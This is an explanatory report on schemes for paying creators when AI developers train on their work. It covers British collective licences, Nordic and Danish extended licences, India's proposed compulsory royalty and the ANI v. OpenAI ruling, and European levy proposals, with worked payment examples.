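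A business pays CLA according to a price list, called a tariff, based on its industry and number of professional staff, as explained in Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. Staff can then copy from any work the licence covers, within limits, without reporting each copy. Societies instead rely on surveys, samples and their members' own records to find out whose work people used. To earn money from magazine articles, for example, an ALCS member had to submit each article's title, month, approximate length and the magazine's serial number by 31 October, according to The Freelance's *Time to claim cash for copying of your words* (2026). Members can't claim for newspaper articles.

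Each organisation that handles the money deducts its costs. The table follows £1 million in licence fees to the author of one book. The numbers are invented, except for the £36 that ALCS takes from a new member's first payment.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Businesses pay for their licences | £1,000,000 |
| The licensing agency keeps 10 percent | £900,000 left |
| Writers get half, publishers the other half | £450,000 |
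| The writers' society keeps 10 percent | £405,000 left |
| One book accounts for 0.01 percent of the copying | £40.50 |
| The society deducts its joining fee | £4.50 |

The author pays the fee only once, so next year she would keep the whole £40.50. Real payments are often larger. In September 2026 the society was due to pay £12.4 million to 31,569 members, an average of £394, according to ALCS's *Your distribution questions answered* (2026). About a quarter of its members were due a payment then, though most writers get their money in March.

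Some money goes unpaid because the writer has died, moved or never heard of the society. ALCS invites writers to search its website for money it has collected for them. Under rules that Britain took from an EU directive, if a society can't find the owner within three years of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, it may treat the money as undistributable. Its members then decide how to use the money.

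### The British licence for AI training

CLA planned to launch a licence for generative AI in the third quarter of 2025, but missed the date. In December its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the launch would come in the next year (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). In March 2026 PLS began asking publishers to join. By then, CLA had built an online store of licensed texts and started early talks with AI companies (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026).

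The licence covers text only. Buyers can use the text for training, retrieval and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection. Publishers choose which works to include and which of the three uses to allow, and they can still make their own deals, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. CLA's ordinary business licence lets customers copy from works they can already read, whereas the new one also supplies the text. CLA's product page, *AI solution*, also lists an indemnity for buyers, which is a promise to cover certain losses if someone makes a claim against them.

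Illustrators and photographers are not in the scheme, even when their pictures appear in a licensed book. Reema Selhi of DACS told the committee that a developer might have taken the same picture from a book, a cover or someone else's photograph of a gallery wall. Before working out terms, DACS and PICSEL want to know where developers get their images.

A book author who wants to take part has to ask ALCS, and her publisher has to ask PLS. CLA invites businesses to enquire but publishes no price, and neither CLA nor PLS has named an AI developer that has bought the licence. After a publishers' conference in autumn 2026, PLS still described collective licensing as "a possible route". Yahoo became the first customer of a separate scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, in November, but that licence covers AI search, according to Guaglione's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’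 collective AI content licensing model* (2026).

Tom West, who runs PLS, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect buyers: good text is getting harder to scrape, lawsuits are making unlicensed text riskier to use, and AI companies know they need human writing. But when DACS offered AI companies a bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some of them available nowhere else, none would pay. Selhi thought this was because they could probably get the content elsewhere for nothing.

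Dederding sees more interest from ordinary companies that want to train small language models for their own business and worry about breaking the law. That could suit specialist publishers. PLS reports strong demand for news, academic journals, medical texts, reference works and material in local languages, but does not list novels or poetry.

The fee per book will depend on how many books a buyer takes. If a developer paid £10 million for 200,000 titles, each title would earn £50. After a 10 percent deduction and an equal split with the publisher, the author would get £22.50. If a hospital software company paid £1 million for 2,000 medical titles, each author would get £225 on the same terms. At the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins obtained, the 200,000 books would cost $1 billion.

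British writers have already received some money for AI use of their work through workplace licences. In 2025 the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) changed these licences so that employees can paste passages from lawfully acquired works into an AI tool, for instance to ask for a summary. The permission doesn't cover training. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) made its first payments from this in September 2026 but gave no total. CLA could add the permission quickly because the customers already had licences and the societies already had a way of paying writers, whereas a training licence has to attract AI developers who have never been CLA's customers.

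### The government's opt-out plan

British copyright law allows copying for data analysis only in non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies do it too unless rights holders opted out, as in the EU. Only 3 percent of respondents to the consultation supported this, while 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part and many were creators, so the figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show that the plan had little support among the people it was meant to reassure.

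Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who now campaigns for creators, gave the Lords committee two objections. He can't opt out recordings of his choral music, because choirs make and broadcast them without asking him. And when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10 percent of eligible people used it. Many had missed the email or hadn't understood what it meant. Others may not have minded, but a developer can't tell from someone's silence which reason applies.

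The proposal also made licences harder to sell while it was under discussion, because developers had little reason to pay for uses that Parliament might soon make free. DACS approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the outcome.

Many artists and writers seem willing to license their work. In DACS's survey of 1,000 artists, 84 percent said they would do so for payment. About 81 percent of writers in an ALCS survey would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Neither survey included a price, so artists who support payment in principle may still reject £22.50.

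Hersey (2026) reports in *UK to launch AI copyright license market* that by January 2026 the culture minister had admitted the government did not yet have a way forward on an opt-out mechanism. The government was also about to test a national marketplace for digital content. Newton-Rex had already called this "a solution in search of a problem", since several private marketplaces exist.

The Lords committee published its conclusions on 6 March. It told the government to rule out the exception and put licensing first, with detailed disclosure of training data (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and copyright*, 2026). It also advised against any reform that would weaken the incentive to license (DLA Piper, 2026). The government's report followed later that month. Ministers no longer had a preferred option and announced a review of creators' control over their work.

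Little has changed since then for a writer who wants to be paid. *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in July publishers used the Anthropic settlement to press ministers to make AI companies buy licences. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for compulsory disclosure, and in August the government responded by promising to look at best practice as part of its review.

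Even a duty to buy licences might help publishers more than writers, because publishers often control the rights. *Copyright and AI in the UK*, an academic response to the consultation, therefore proposes giving authors, artists and performers a legal right to a share of whatever AI developers pay to intermediaries. A freelance journalist who had signed away her copyright could then claim a share of her newspaper's AI income, which she usually can't do now. The response also proposes letting developers do research freely before they put a product on the market.

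### Licences that cover people who never joined

A voluntary licence covers only the creators who sign up. Wolters Kluwer points out that small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so, although AI may hurt them most. Developers get an incomplete collection of works, and the creators left out get no money.

The Nordic countries faced a similar problem with radio. Their broadcasters had agreements with music societies, but they also played songs by composers who belonged to none, and tracing each composer wasn't practical. The countries solved this in the early 1960s with extended collective licences, according to Axhamn (2019). A society has to represent a substantial number of the rightsholders in a field before the law extends its licence to the others, who can then claim their share of the money.

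Suppose a developer pays £1 million for an extended licence to 1 million articles, or £1 each. The society's members wrote 200,000 of them. If non-members claim for only 5 percent of the other 800,000, the society pays out £240,000 and has £760,000 left. It could save the money for later claims or spend it on grants. If it instead shared the full £1 million among the claimed articles, each would earn £4.17. Members would then earn more if the society found fewer non-members, so an extended licence needs an independent check on how hard the society looks for them.

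*ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a presentation on the Swedish experience, lists poor information to and about rightsholders and a lack of openness in negotiations among the problems. It also mentions disputes in which buyers of licences, television channels and a hotel, accused collecting societies of abusing a dominant position. A developer that wants every Danish newspaper article has no other seller to turn to if only one society can license them all. That bargaining power might also get small creators a better price than they could get alone.

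On 8 December 2025 the Danish culture ministry approved the country's first extended licence for text and data mining and the use of works in AI tools (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The approval allows a collecting society to make agreements that also bind rightsholders who aren't its members, but a developer still has to sign one. According to IRIS, a European legal bulletin, the licence is meant for uses that Denmark's data mining exceptions don't already permit.

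That limit matters a great deal. Wolters Kluwer notes that a national licence can't override the EU's text-and-data-mining exception, so it applies only where the owner has validly objected under Article 4. For an illustrator in an EU country with such a licence, there are three possibilities:

| Has she objected to data mining? | Has she withdrawn from the extended licence? | What a commercial developer can do |
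|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | Train on her pictures for free |
| Yes | No | Train on them under the licence and pay the society |
| Yes | Yes | Ask her directly or leave them out |

Extended licences are meant to help people who have never heard of them. Here, an illustrator who is unaware of the rules and takes no action is in the first row and earns nothing. To get paid, she has to object to one rule but not the other. A society could help her only if the law also let it object on behalf of non-members.

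Spain tried to introduce an extended licence for AI in November 2024 and withdrew the draft decree two months later, after authors' organisations opposed it. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner withdrew from the licence, but didn't explain how they could do that with a model they had already trained. A radio station can easily comply with a withdrawal by no longer playing the song, but an AI developer may have to train the model again.

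A national licence also covers only one country. A developer that trains in several EU countries would need a licence in each, and might pay twice for works it had already licensed directly from a large publisher. Wolters Kluwer still considers extended licensing the most balanced of the collective models, but thinks it would need new EU legislation to work well. It sees more immediate promise in shared technical systems for voluntary licences, modelled on the online advertising exchanges that already handle billions of tiny transactions a day.

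### What Nordic societies offer AI developers

Nordic collecting societies have published more principles than licences. Five music societies agreed in April 2025 that developers should pay for training a model, for running a service with it and for the use of its output, according to Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025). Stim offers developers a licence based on these principles, but it is voluntary and does not cover non-members.

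The region's text and image societies also want every stage to require permission, from training models to users putting material into prompts. In Kopiosto's *A joint statement on AI licensing from the Nordic Reproduction Rights Organisations*, they add that if a developer won't disclose its sources, people must assume it has used protected works without permission. This is their negotiating position, and developers have no general duty to accept it. Collective licences for AI training remain rare across the EU, according to member states' replies to a questionnaire that Poland sent through the Council of the EU in January 2025.

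The societies may also be offering more than they have the right to sell. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), a Finnish ministerial adviser, asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when their licences include uses that a copyright exception already makes free. An EU directive on collecting societies requires them to negotiate in good faith and charge reasonable fees. Still considers it clear that developers need permission to include protected works in a model's output, and that they don't need it for anything an exception covers. It is uncertain how far the exceptions cover generative AI.

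A Finnish company might pay €10,000 for a licence to train on 1,000 articles. If the owners of 800 of them have never validly objected, the company has spent €8,000 on permission it didn't need. The society could reply that the licence gives the company certainty, since courts in three countries disagree about what counts as a valid objection. That argument would weaken if the EU's judges followed Advocate General Szpunar and confirmed that Article 4 generally covers training. Companies could then ask for a lower price or a licence limited to works whose owners had objected.

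### Whether societies could license the open web

Gervais and Finlay think collecting societies are well placed to license works for AI because they have handled mass copying before, such as radio broadcasts and photocopied journal articles. A developer that trained on millions of books could buy one licence from a society instead of approaching every author. They accept that societies will need better databases and clearer mandates for AI.

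Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, disagrees. In a 2026 *PNAS* article, she argues that collective licensing would fail because training sets drawn from the web contain too many works with unknown owners, and each work is worth too little. Sag makes much the same objection.

Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different works in mind. A society for book authors knows most of its repertoire. ALCS has more than 130,000 members, but the C4 dataset alone draws on 15 million websites. An extended licence wouldn't solve this problem, because a society first has to represent a substantial number of people in the field. A society might do so for journalists or illustrators, but none represents a substantial number of the people who write product reviews, most of whom have never thought of themselves as rightsholders.

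Collective payment stops making sense when finding an owner costs more than the owner would be paid. If a fund paid a photographer 17 cents a picture and finding her cost $31, as much as the Anthropic settlement's administrator expected to spend on each book, she would need at least 183 pictures in the dataset for her payment to exceed that cost. But if she already belonged to a society that could add the money to her next payment for 50 cents, three pictures would be enough.

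Samuelson and Sag are therefore right about most of the web, where owners are unknown and the first cost applies, while Gervais and Finlay are right about members of existing collecting societies, for whom the second cost is more accurate. An extended licence can permit a developer to use works by people nobody has found, but it provides no way to get money to them.

Newton-Rex thinks these practical difficulties are an excuse. At Stability AI he helped license 800,000 songs from an audio company for a share of revenue, and he told the committee that licensing is a solved problem. He blames a lack of will, and knows of investors who refused to fund an AI company because it paid for its training data and its rivals didn't. The songs all came from one seller, so the deal is little evidence that licensing from 800,000 separate owners would be practical. But the investors' objection would apply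 even to a collecting society with perfect records.

### Selling permission where training is free

A collecting society mainly sells permission, which has little value where the law already allows the use. If other American courts follow Judge Alsup's reasoning in the Anthropic case, a developer would need only $2 million to buy 200,000 second-hand books for scanning, assuming they cost $10 each. A society could charge somewhat more for clean digital files that save the work of scanning, but not the $1 billion that the same number of books would cost at HarperCollins's price.

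The society could still sell access to text behind paywalls, permission to reproduce passages in answers, and the right to use works whose owners have objected to mining. News and specialist publishers have the most to gain from these, while an illustrator whose portfolio is on an open website has almost nothing left to license.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone of MIT and Andrew Ting want to change this with a new right called a "learnright". Added to the existing rights in copyright law, it would give creators control over the use of their works for machine learning. Developers could no longer rely on the argument that training is fair use and would have to obtain a licence, which would give them a reason to pay the society for its permission.

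A developer would pay more per work if more owners bargained together. In the earlier example of 100 million similar works, an illustrator who exercised her learnright alone could ask for only about 43 cents a picture, because the developer could do without her work. If an extended licence let one society bargain for nearly everyone, it could ask for closer to $8. The society would also be a monopoly, so someone would have to stop it from overcharging. In Britain, the Copyright Tribunal already settles disputes about societies' tariffs.

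A learnright wouldn't identify the owner of an anonymous picture or make it cheaper to send someone 17 cents. It could also keep small developers and university spin-offs out of the market if they couldn't afford the licence. A law could reduce that problem by charging them less or exempting research.

Britain's experience suggests that a learnright would also be hard to enforce. CLA and the Lords committee's witnesses say British law already requires developers to get permission for commercial training, so in their view Britain already has something close to a learnright. Yet CLA's licence still has no announced buyer. Developers can train in another country and offer the finished model to British users, which makes claims about training as hard to prove as Getty's was. A learnright would therefore have most effect in the United States, where many of the largest developers are based. Elsewhere,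 it would have to cover every model on sale in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

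## India's proposed compulsory licence

An Indian government committee wants the law to give every AI developer a licence automatically and to charge for it once the developer's models make money. British and Nordic collecting societies, by contrast, have to persuade developers to buy their licences. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees India's Copyright Office, set up the committee in April 2025. The committee explained its plan that December in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). Developers would pay for past as well as future training, and no copyright owner could refuse to take part.

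### How the licence would work

The licence would cover every protected work that a developer can lawfully access. A developer could train on an open website without asking permission. It could not bypass a paywall, but once it had bought access, it could train on the content behind it. For example, if a writer sells a newsletter for $5 a month, a developer could subscribe and train on the whole archive.

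The developer would pay no royalty until it earned money from the finished model. From then on, it would owe a fixed percentage of the model's worldwide revenue every year. A second committee, also chosen by the government, would set the percentage and review it every three years. Its members would be officials and experts in law, economics and technology, plus one representative of rightsholders and one of developers. Either side could challenge the rate in court. The plan gives no figure, but it mentions an earlier compulsory licence under which India's FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2 percent of their advertising revenue.

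A developer that had already trained on protected works would also owe the royalty if it earns money from the resulting model. An illustrator could therefore earn royalties from drawings that a crawler copied years ago.

A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or film. Developers would tell the collective in general terms what kinds of material they had used and where they got it, but they wouldn't have to list individual works. These disclosures would help the collective divide the money between pictures and text, for instance, but wouldn't show whose pictures a developer had used.

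Each organisation would then pay individual creators under its own rules. Creators who belong to no society could also claim a share, but only if they registered their works with the organisation for that class of work. Those who didn't register because they had never heard of the scheme would get nothing, although developers could still use their work.

India has four registered copyright societies, which cover sound recordings, films, songs and scripts, but not photographs, drawings or news articles. Other non-profit societies could join the collective if they represented enough of their field. In fields with no society, the government would nominate people to represent creators on the collective's board.

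### What a registered creator could earn

At a rate of 2 percent, a developer earning $10 billion a year would owe $200 million. If a fifth of that went to pictures and the organisation handling pictures kept 10 percent for its costs, $36 million would remain. The table divides this hypothetical sum equally among all registered pictures.

| Pictures registered | Payment per picture | Illustrator with 300 pictures |
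|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $3.60 | $1,080 |
| 100 million | $0.36 | $108 |
| 1 billion | $0.036 | $10.80 |

She would receive this every year from each developer of that size. But her earnings per picture would fall as other people registered more pictures.

*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, doubts that the organisations could check who made each work and remove duplicates. Even at 1 cent a picture, checking a billion pictures would cost $10 million, more than a quarter of the money in this example. The centre also expects equal shares to be too small to encourage or support creative work. That is probably right if a billion pictures are registered, but $1,080 a year would matter to many illustrators.

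### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted an exception that would let them train AI for free. The committee replied that creators would then have no way to seek compensation, even when they lost customers to AI-generated works, and would have less reason to make new work.

It also rejected a copyright exception that would let creators opt out. Large companies can negotiate a fee by threatening to opt out, but small creators often don't know they can object, and can't check whether a developer has respected their objection. The low opt-out rates that Peukert and Newton-Rex reported support this argument.

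Rightsholders' representatives unanimously preferred voluntary licensing. The committee considered this impractical because the web may contain the work of a billion owners. Developers could also avoid negotiations by using copies that Common Crawl and LAION had already collected or listed. Established developers already have their data, so a duty to buy licences would fall mainly on newcomers. Extended collective licences would need fewer negotiations, but a society that controlled a whole field could hold out for a very high price.

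The committee also considered dividing royalties according to each work's influence, including the Shapley method that Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed. It concluded that nobody had shown an attribution method to work on complex generative models, so it chose a flat rate. It didn't want to copy India's existing statutory licence for broadcasters, because setting those rates takes years and broadcasters have to find and pay individual owners.

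Another reason to forbid refusals is that gaps in the training data could make models biased. This is a weak reason for binding small creators, because developers would lose little data if as few of them opted out as in Newton-Rex's scheme. Large publishers would be more likely to opt out, because they could sell their own licences. The ban therefore matters mostly for them, but it would also bind an illustrator who objects to AI on principle.

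### Objections from the technology industry

Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted developers to be free to train on anything they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, in machine-readable form for open web pages or by contract for closed ones. BSA, a software trade group, warned that models trained only on small licensed collections would repeat those collections' biases. This objection applies to voluntary licensing, since the compulsory licence would cover everything a developer could lawfully access.

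The Cyril Shroff Centre thinks developers could easily avoid the royalty by training abroad, as they can in Britain, because India's Copyright Act applies only to copying in India. The centre expects companies to do so, which would hurt India's own AI industry without bringing creators any money.

Parliament could prevent this by charging every company that sells AI services in India, wherever it trains its models. But the payment would then have little to do with copying. *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) suggests in its title that the plan may be a tax. The flat rate already makes it resemble one, because a developer that trained on 1,000 protected works would pay the same percentage as one that used a billion.

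A royalty on worldwide revenue could also take too much of a developer's income. If India supplied 5 percent of a developer's revenue, a 2 percent royalty on its worldwide revenue would equal 40 percent of its Indian revenue. If 50 countries each charged the same royalty, the developer would have no revenue left. A royalty on Indian revenue alone would avoid this, but in the example above it would raise $10 million instead of $200 million.

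Start-ups mainly worry that they would owe the royalty even while losing money. At 2 percent, a company with $1 million in revenue and $3 million in expenses would still owe $20,000. India's technology ministry supports the licence but suggested exempting companies below a certain revenue. Most of the committee thought this unnecessary, since small companies would owe little and pay nothing in advance. But an exemption would cost creators very little, because a hundred such start-ups would pay a total of $2 million, 1 percent of what a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay.

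### Objections from creators

Creators mainly object to losing the right to refuse. Indian music companies, broadcasters and news publishers all told the committee that developers should need their consent. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the proposal, points out that the government has changed its position since February 2024, when the commerce ministry considered existing law adequate and expected developers to ask permission for commercial uses that fair dealing didn't cover.

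India could pay creators by default and still let them withdraw, as the Cyril Shroff Centre suggests. The committee would reply that a right to refuse does little for creators who can't enforce it, but those creators would still be paid. The Centre thinks developers would lose less data this way than under the EU's opt-out, since owners who stayed in would earn royalties. It also warns that without a way to withdraw, owners may put more of their work behind paywalls, where the public can't see it either.

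The committee would apply the duty to obtain works lawfully only to future training and leave earlier downloads to the courts. The centre argues that if the licence covered past training without that duty, courts would have to treat training on pirated copies as licensed. An Indian author in the position of the writers who sued Anthropic might then receive a share of the royalty instead of damages.

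The plan also relies on societies that don't reach most creators. The committee concedes that most Indian societies have incomplete memberships, and letting non-members register would help only those who know about the scheme. The centre adds that rightsholders and developers would have too little say over the rate, because each group would have only one member on the rate-setting committee.

### The ruling in ANI v. OpenAI

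The committee assumed that developers needed permission to train on protected works. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court provisionally decided that they didn't, in a case that the news agency ANI had brought against OpenAI over the use of its reports. He refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright.

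He held that storing ANI's works did not infringe its copyright, according to Prasad's *'OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement'* (2026). He also treated the training as fair dealing, according to Kishor's *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (2026). The Copyright Act permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". In *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, Verma considers extending this provision to commercial training the most consequential part of the ruling. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing and not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

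If the ruling stands, developers will not need a licence for training that counts as fair dealing. Parliament could still make them pay, but the new law would have to impose the royalty even on fair dealing, as the Cyril Shroff Centre pointed out before the ruling.

The judge's practical reasoning is less of a problem for the plan. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he found that developing language models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. The committee rejected voluntary licensing for much the same reason, and its single licence, which requires no upfront payment, would avoid this problem.

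The ruling could also make the plan more attractive to rightsholders. In 2025 they could hope that the courts would force developers to negotiate, so a compulsory licence looked like a loss of control. If ANI loses its appeal, they will have little control to give up, and they would at least receive a royalty under the licence.

The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 on whether AI-generated works can have copyright and who is liable when they infringe someone else's, but it had not prepared the paper by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay matters for the royalty because if AI-generated pictures qualified for copyright, one person could register millions of them and take a large share of the money. Parliament would also have to amend the Copyright Act before anyone could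 collect a royalty.

### Australia's search for a way to pay

Australia started from the opposite position. In October 2025 its government ruled out a free exception for AI training, and in July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that artists should control the use and price of their work. By September, however, ministers were reportedly considering a plan to protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. In an open letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), rightsholders' groups objected that the plan would let developers take works without permission and destroy the market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which speaks for illustrators and photographers as well as large companies, added that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their work's value. A quota of deals could leave small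 creators with nothing, since developers could meet it by signing with large publishers.

On 24 November a parliamentary committee on AI released a final report with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026). It supported finding a new way to pay artists whose work is used to train AI. The governing Labor party won the opposition Coalition's support for changing the law, but the music industry remains opposed, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).

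In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music collecting society APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work. It had also complained in its submission that no major AI platform had asked for a licence in Australia in four years. If that is true, Australian musicians' right to refuse, which Indian creators would lose, hasn't brought them any offers from those platforms.

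A large law firm is exploring a class action for creators. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Karnika Bansal (2026) thinks that neither the committee's report nor the possible lawsuit yet answers the hard question of who gets paid and who gets asked for permission. The lawsuit would also lack the fixed damages that led Anthropic to settle, because Australian courts generally award damages for proven losses, with an extra sum if the copying was flagrant. An illustrator might therefore have to show how much money she lost because of the training.

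## European proposals for a levy on AI revenue

Like India's planned royalty, two European proposals would take a percentage of AI companies' revenue regardless of which works each company had used. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, suggested a levy in March 2026 to pay for new cultural work. In November, Open Future, a European think tank, proposed a fund for creators, publishers and public institutions such as libraries. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* points out that India's royalty would go only to registered rightsholders.

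Both proposals resemble the private copying levies that many European countries have charged for decades. Germany introduced the first in 1965, when tape recorders let people copy music at home. Nobody could track what each household taped, so the law allowed the copying and added a charge to every recorder. Many countries now apply the levy to phones and hard drives too, and collecting societies distribute the money. Unlike a family's tape of an album, however, an image generator can compete with the people whose work was copied, for example by taking an illustrator's clients.

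### Mistral's levy

In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch argues that American and Chinese developers train under permissive copyright rules or none, while European developers face a patchwork of laws and an opt-out that doesn't work. He proposes a levy on every company that sells AI models or services in Europe, including foreign companies. According to Columbia Gorge News, Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that the company had in mind 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* mentions a report of 1 to 5 percent, which Mistral did not confirm.

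The money would go into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Mensch promises nothing to the people whose works trained the models. A film-maker whose work no developer copied could receive a grant, while a retired photographer with thousands of pictures in LAION-5B would get nothing.

In return, nobody could sue a developer for training on material that is publicly accessible on the web. Developers and publishers could still sign licences for other uses. The legal protection could be worth much more than the levy costs. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, for instance, equals a 1.5 percent levy on $100 billion of revenue. Mistral has its own reason to want protection. A month earlier, the French news site Mediapart had accused it of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs, but that such popular works appear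 online too often for it to exclude them completely.

Critics quoted in European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* call the levy a "get out of jail free card". They object that creators could neither refuse the use of their work nor set a price for it.

### Open Future's fund

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a levy on companies that sell access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company is based or where the training took place. An illustrator therefore wouldn't need to prove that a developer had copied her drawings, or where the copying happened.

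The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund. Open Future hasn't proposed a percentage. Its earlier plan, which Keller put forward in *Beyond AI and copyright* in 2025, had a broader base. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* describes that base as revenue from AI systems and other services built on such models.

When one company builds on another's model, a levy could apply only to the fees for model access or to both companies' revenue. Suppose a translation firm pays a developer €1 million a year for access and earns €10 million from its own customers. At 1.5 percent, a levy on model access alone would raise €15,000. A levy on both companies' revenue would raise €165,000, but would count the €1 million twice.

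A levy on model access is harder to calculate for a company that uses its own model in a free product, such as AI summaries in a search engine. Open Future would treat some of these uses as if the company had sold access, but hasn't settled how to count them. If each summary were valued at a tenth of a cent, 10 billion summaries would add €10 million to the revenue subject to the levy, and a 1.5 percent levy on that would come to €150,000. At 1 cent each, it would come to €1.5 million.

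In exchange for the payment, owners would lose their right under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive to opt out of training on public content. They could keep work out of training only by putting it behind a paywall or another access control. That is easy for a newsletter writer with paying subscribers, but an illustrator who needs new clients to find her portfolio would in practice lose her right to refuse. The plan would not cover retrieval, and a news site could still charge for it.

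The levy would exempt research and the development and release of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A company that sold access to such a model would have to pay. Open Future still has to decide exactly which activities would be exempt.

The larger part of the fund would go through collecting societies to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A smaller but "significant, fixed share" would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future does not specify the sizes of these shares. It proposes paying institutions because they look after much of the public material on which developers train.

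Austria divided its private copying levy this way, giving half to social and cultural institutions for creators. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this on condition that the institutions benefited the people entitled to the money. A library that serves the general public might not meet that condition, so Open Future's plan would probably need its own legal basis for the institutions' share.

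Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences that let people share their work freely, would go further. Its *Key Issues* (2026) lists a levy-funded fund for open information. The fund would avoid the cost of finding owners by giving nobody an individual right to payment, so an illustrator could not claim any of the money.

### What the Parliament and the Commission want

The European Parliament, which adopted a resolution on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026, prefers licences that owners can refuse. In its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), prepared for that vote, Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators and small companies. It opposed giving developers a global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Mistral's levy would be a percentage of revenue, not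 a fixed sum, but the committee's objection also fits it, because one payment would cover everyone's work and no owner could negotiate.

The committee was more open to a general payment for past use. It wanted the European Commission to look for an immediate way to pay for that use where no licensing market yet exists. It also wanted EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it.

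The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to explore ways of making licences easier to agree, but its reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), does not mention a levy. In September the Commission opened a consultation on AI and three other copyright questions, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Open Future wrote its plan as a contribution to that consultation. OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, expects any legislative proposal during 2027, according to its notice *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*.

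Germany has been gathering governments that want the European Commission to act. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported 11 on 17 November. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) reported 15 three days later, including France, Poland and Spain, but Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported 13 in December. The governments agree that AI companies should pay creators, but not necessarily through a levy.

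### Peukert's case for a payment fixed by law

The economist Christian Peukert, who studied the Unsplash photographers, had given the Parliament different advice in December 2025. In his briefing, he recommends a statutory licence, with an independent authority setting the royalty. His mathematical model is also relevant to the levies, because they too combine open access with a percentage of revenue.

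The value of AI to its users depends on how much of the existing material developers may use and on how many new works keep it fresh:

*A* = *σ*ᵞ × *D* × *μ*ᵐ

*A* is the most any user would pay for AI, *D* is the stock of existing works, and *σ* is the share of those works that developers may use. *μ* compares the number of new works people make with the number needed to replace those that go out of date. It equals 1 when there are enough new works and 0.8 when a fifth are missing. The exponents γ and m set how much gaps in coverage and a lack of new works hurt.

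A royalty pays for the new works. If AI companies' sales are *S*, the royalty rate is *r* and administration takes a share *τ*, the pool left for creators is:

*F* = (1 − *τ*) × *r* × *S*

A 10 percent royalty on sales of $1 billion would raise $100 million, leaving $90 million to distribute after 10 percent overhead. Peukert seeks the lowest royalty that would pay for enough new works to keep the stock of works up to date. A higher royalty would make AI more expensive without making it more useful.

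He sets the size of the market from an American survey that measured how much money people would want in return for giving up AI. It put the benefit to users, beyond what they pay, at about $97 billion a year. He assumes that creators who go unpaid make 21 percent fewer new works, a figure from the Unsplash study. The results, in billions of dollars a year, are:

| Rule | Total benefit to society | Users' benefit | Creators' gain after costs |
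|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence with the best royalty | 98.8 | 96.7 | almost 0 |
| Voluntary licences, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 32.2 |
| Free use, no opt-out | 79.8 | not given | 0 |
| Free use with an opt-out | 73.9 | not given | 0 |

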